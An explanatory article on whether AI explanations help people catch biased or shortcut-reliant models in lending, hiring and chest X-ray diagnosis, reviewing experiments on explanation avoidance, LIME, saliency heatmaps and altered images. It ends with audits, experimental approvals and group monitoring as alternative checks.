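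According to a summary of *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat two borrowers equally when explanations showed that race and gender had raised one borrower's predicted risk. The summary also gives this as a relative increase of 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%. The change did not depend on how accurate participants believed the prediction was, so they were apparently objecting to how the model worked.

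*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, found that about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Some participants got a fixed $0.50 bonus, and others got a $1.00 bonus that depended on repayment. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the risk scores, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

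Participants don't seem to have been avoiding extra reading. The difference between the two pay schemes almost vanished when Chan replaced race and gender with an arbitrary detail, which the trial's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, describes as an odd or even phone number. Participants also disapproved of wilful ignorance in others. When they could cut the earnings of people who had accepted biased recommendations, they imposed penalties 51% higher on those who had chosen not to find out about the bias.

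A lender that pays loan officers based on repayment, as many do in some form, should therefore probably not make explanations optional. But showing explanations to everyone only helps if they reveal the bias. The registration describes one SHAP explanation that covered only the borrower's finances and another that added race and gender, so a reader's chance of noticing the bias depended on which version they got. American lenders are not allowed to use race or sex to judge an applicant, so a biased model is more likely to rely on proxies, such as a postcode that mostly reflects race. A list of factors will then show only the postcode.

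Chan's second experiment, which had no fairness trade-off, found another reason that people pass up useful explanations. The model rated a loan high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment, and participants said how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years studying for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because they would now know the score was too harsh if the gap had caused it. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan explained this reasoning to them.

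#### Overrides that change who bears the errors

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations help people correct a biased model. They had 600 lay people read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. The model's advice was wrong for six biographies, labeling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

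The researchers built two models that gave identical advice on these biographies. One relied on words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other on words that predict gender, including "husband" and "wife" but also less obvious ones such as "dance". Two groups of participants saw the advice with the important words highlighted by LIME, and a third saw only the advice.

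| | Advice alone | Job-related words highlighted | Gendered words highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Advice overridden | 40.4% | 39.0% | 43.5% |
| Wrong advice overridden (share of all decisions) | 25.0% | 23.0% | 25.7% |
| Right advice overridden (share of all decisions) | 15.5% | 16.0% | 17.8% |
| Women professors called teachers | 41.3% | 41.1% | 36.6% |
| Men professors called teachers | 21.9% | 17.0% | 26.9% |

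Highlighting gendered words led participants to override more of the model's advice, but they became no better at choosing which advice to override. They made fewer mistakes about women professors and more about men, which narrowed the gap from 19.3 points to 9.7. Part of the original gap came from the study's design, because the model had mislabelled all of these women and none of these men.

The job-related words are more worrying because they widened the gap to 24.1 points, although the advice was just as biased as before. An explanation that lists only factors that seem legitimate can apparently reassure people about a model whose errors still fall mostly on one group.

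Participants also rated the model as less fair when it highlighted gendered words. Those who thought it unfair overrode it more, but were no better at telling right advice from wrong. The participants were lay people doing an unfamiliar task, and professional recruiters or loan officers might do better. Still, the experiment gives no reason to treat overrides as evidence that reviewers are correcting bias.

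### Do heatmaps expose false cues?

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data for the wrong reason. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) mentions pneumonia models that learned to recognise the hospital system a scan came from, because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than others. Another model detected hip fractures partly by the type of scanner.

Shortcuts are hard to notice because they usually give the right answer. A model that relies on which scanner took the image will be right about most patients as long as the hospital keeps sending its fracture cases to the same machine. Each right answer appears to show that the model can detect fractures, and the model fails only when the hospital starts sending those cases to a different scanner.

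In theory, a heatmap that highlights the wrong part of the image can reveal the shortcut, but only if heatmaps reliably show where the model found its evidence. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2021, final version 2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven ways of making heatmaps with radiologists' outlines. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten findings, and three others drew a second set to show how well radiologists agree. The researchers scored each outline by dividing the area it shared with the reference by the total area the two covered.

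Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven heatmap methods, but its average overlap was still 26.6% worse than the radiologists'. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* gives the average gap in the published version as 24%. For lung lesions, the gap was 76.2%. The heatmaps did worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes, or appeared in several places. They beat the radiologists on two findings, including consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

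The results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, show why a misplaced heatmap is hard to interpret. Given one X-ray with a device and one without, the model ranked them correctly 97% of the time, but the hottest point on the heatmap fell on the device only 36% of the time. The model was probably using the device, and the heatmap was probably wrong. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to tell whether the model or the heatmap is wrong when the two don't match, and a radiologist who sees a patch of colour over the shoulder has the same difficulty.

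#### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in models, so they knew what the flaw was. In one case, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty, then trained a model to estimate bone age. They counted a model as faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays changed its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. They also tested a striped pattern and a blurred background as shortcuts.

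When the researchers ran the explanations on images with the tag, the heatmaps highlighted it, but they tended to do so even when the model didn't rely on the tag. Someone who didn't suspect a problem would probably look at images without the tag, and on those the explanations gave no clear warning. None of the methods reliably detected the blur.

In some of these tests, the heatmaps from faulty and sound models looked different even on images without a tag. But using that difference to find a fault requires a sound copy of the same model for comparison, and a hospital that had one would use it instead of the faulty model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more optimistic assessment of using some explanations to detect unknown shortcuts. However, a radiologist looking at a single set of explanations wouldn't necessarily notice a difference that a researcher can measure between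 two sets.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. The table gives the median answer, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warned about shortcuts | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warned about shortcuts |
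|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People rejected the faulty model only when they knew to look for shortcuts and saw how much the model relied on named concepts, such as stripes. Someone has to think of a concept before it can be tested, so this method is useful mainly for confirming shortcuts that people already suspect.

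The result is slightly more encouraging than the paper's title implies. Without any warning, people who saw heatmaps rated the sound model 4 and the faulty one 3, while those who saw only predictions rated both 4. The heatmaps made people hesitate, and a hospital with similar doubts might run more tests. But in the *JAMA* trial of biased models, clinicians had to make decisions about patients, and heatmaps that plainly showed the bias hardly helped them.

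Reviewers can't see some of the shortcuts that models use. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes models that diagnose Alzheimer's disease from MRI scans using signs of the patient's sex and race that people can't see in the image. If a heatmap marked the region containing those signs, a reviewer would see only ordinary brain tissue highlighted.

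### Reviewing the model instead of the case

Experts can often find such problems by examining the model itself. The best-known example comes from the 1990s, when researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model consisted of readable rules, one of which scored asthma as a sign of lower risk. As Rich Caruana and colleagues explained in a 2015 paper, doctors had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had lowered their death rate.

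The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia was accurate for the patients in the data, so checking predictions against outcomes would have confirmed it. But the data didn't show what happens to people with both conditions who don't get intensive care. Only someone who knew about asthma could see that the model would send home patients who needed that care. A neural network trained on the same data made better predictions, but the researchers chose not to use it because it had probably learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody could identify.

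Developers have since found ways to inspect models that aren't written as lists of rules. One is to look for patterns across many explanations, as in the earlier example of heatmaps centred on chest drains. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, a method that sorts many heatmaps into groups that may each reflect a different strategy. An expert can then examine a few groups instead of thousands of images.

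Another approach ranks the concepts that a model relies on. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) applied it to a model that handles both images and text, using the task of separating normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the top concepts was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. Patients with wires are more likely to be ill, but mostly because doctors give wires to patients they already think are ill. More recently, *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) looked for the internal components of a chest X-ray model that carry out a shortcut. According to the paper, nobody had done this before for this kind of medical model.

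#### Altered X-rays

An expert can test a suspicion more directly by changing one thing in an image and checking whether the prediction changes. RoentMod, a tool built by Cooke and colleagues, takes a real chest X-ray and adds a disease that the user describes in words, leaving the rest of the image mostly unchanged.

A radiologist and a radiology resident each checked 400 of these images. They judged 93% realistic. The tool had added the right finding in 89% to 99% of cases for six of the eight diseases tested, and the researchers dropped the other two diseases. The researchers then took X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal, added one disease at a time, and ran the originals and the altered copies through four existing models.

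When one disease was added, all four models also raised their estimates for other diseases, which a model that recognised each disease separately would not do. Ark+ did this least, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentiles. The models seem to have learned that sick patients tend to have several diseases at once. This is true on average, but it leads to false alarms when a patient has only one.

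Some of these increases may be justified. RoentMod often enlarged the heart when the user asked for something else, in 35% to 50% of images for most of the diseases. A model that then reported an enlarged heart was right. The tool may also leave traces that a model can detect but people can't. The two readers saw no unaltered X-rays for comparison, so the 93% may be too high. But the enlarged hearts can't easily explain why adding fluid in the lungs changed the predictions for hernia.

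Altered images can also help repair a model. When Cooke and colleagues included them in training, their new model relied much less on unrelated diseases and got better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. But because each altered image had only one added disease, the model also came to underestimate the chance of a second disease once it had detected a first. Since a repair can introduce new faults like this, someone has to repeat the inspection after each one.

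### Checks that use many decisions

Inspecting a model won't reveal how many good borrowers a lender has refused or whether fraud patterns have changed since last month. Answering those questions requires data from many decisions, which the organisation sometimes has to make a special effort to collect.

| Check | Errors it can reveal | Errors it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit of automatic decisions | Mistakes in cases nobody reviews | Mistakes the auditors also make |
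| Experimental approvals | Wrong refusals | Mistakes among cases outside the experiment |
| Monitoring by group and over time | Group differences and drift | Wrong refusals, unless combined with experimental approvals |
| Comparison with later outcomes | Mistakes that model and expert share | Mistakes in cases that never get an outcome |

#### Random audits

In a random audit, experts review a sample of the cases that the model decided alone. The sample has to be large when errors are rare. If the merchant audited 1,000 of its 82,100 automatic approvals and later found five frauds among them, the total number of frauds in all the automatic approvals could be from about 130 to 960. With 10,000 audited payments and 50 frauds, the range would narrow to about 300 to 540.

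For the merchant, chargebacks provide most of that information for free. The audit is more useful for finding out whether review would have helped. Suppose analysts caught half of the frauds in a sample of 1,000 payments, as they did without the score in the second trial. They would stop two or three, saving the merchant about $730 if each payment was worth $100. But each genuine payment they declined would cost $80, so review would do more harm than good if they declined more than about 1% of the genuine ones. In the trial, they declined 18.7%. Payments with low scores are probably easier to judge, but perhaps not enough to bring that rate below 1%. Although the 410 unseen frauds are a real loss, it may still be right to leave them unreviewed.

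Audits matter more in hospitals, where a missed cancer may take years to appear. An auditor should read the scan without knowing that the model cleared it, ideally with information the model lacked, such as a second type of scan. Otherwise the auditor may repeat the model's mistake.

#### Experimental approvals

A lender can find out directly whether refused applicants would repay only by lending to some of them. Suppose a lender earns $100 on a repaid loan, loses $400 on a default, and refuses everyone with a predicted default rate of 30%. If the prediction is right, each loan to these applicants would lose $50 on average, so lending to 500 of them, chosen at random, would cost about $25,000. The lender would learn their true default rate to within about 4 percentage points. If it turned out to be 15%, the loans would earn $25 each on average, and the lender would have been turning away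 profitable customers.

To learn whether a model is right to reject applicants, a lender has to approve some of them at random. The officers in Zhejiang approved thousands of loans that the model had recommended rejecting, but they picked borrowers they thought well of, so the results don't show whether the others would have repaid.

Experimental lending can harm borrowers as well as lose the lender money, since a person who defaults may end up worse off than if the lender had refused them. Lenders can reduce this harm by lending only small amounts to applicants just below the cutoff, though they then learn less about the people furthest from approval. In screening, a clinic could offer another type of scan to a random sample of the people its readers cleared, but most of them would gain nothing from the extra test.

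#### Monitoring by group and over time

Monitoring means calculating the same figures every month, such as approval rates, default rates and overrides, for each group of customers or patients. Unlike an explanation, it can detect bias through a proxy without anyone having to guess the proxy. In the experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, counting errors by gender would have revealed the bias in both models equally well, including the one whose highlighted words looked harmless.

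Monitoring can reveal a gap in approvals but not its cause. A three-point gap could come from the model, from officers' overrides or from real differences in income, so a lender needs separate figures for the model's recommendations and the final decisions. If the gap appears only in the final decisions, it comes from the overrides, and retraining the model won't help.

Comparing groups also produces false alarms. A bank that checks 20 groups every month, and investigates any difference that would arise by chance 5% of the time, should expect about one such difference a month even if nothing is wrong. It can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence or waiting to see whether a difference lasts, but it will then take longer to find a real problem. Collecting enough data on a small group may take years, and the bank may have replaced the model by then.
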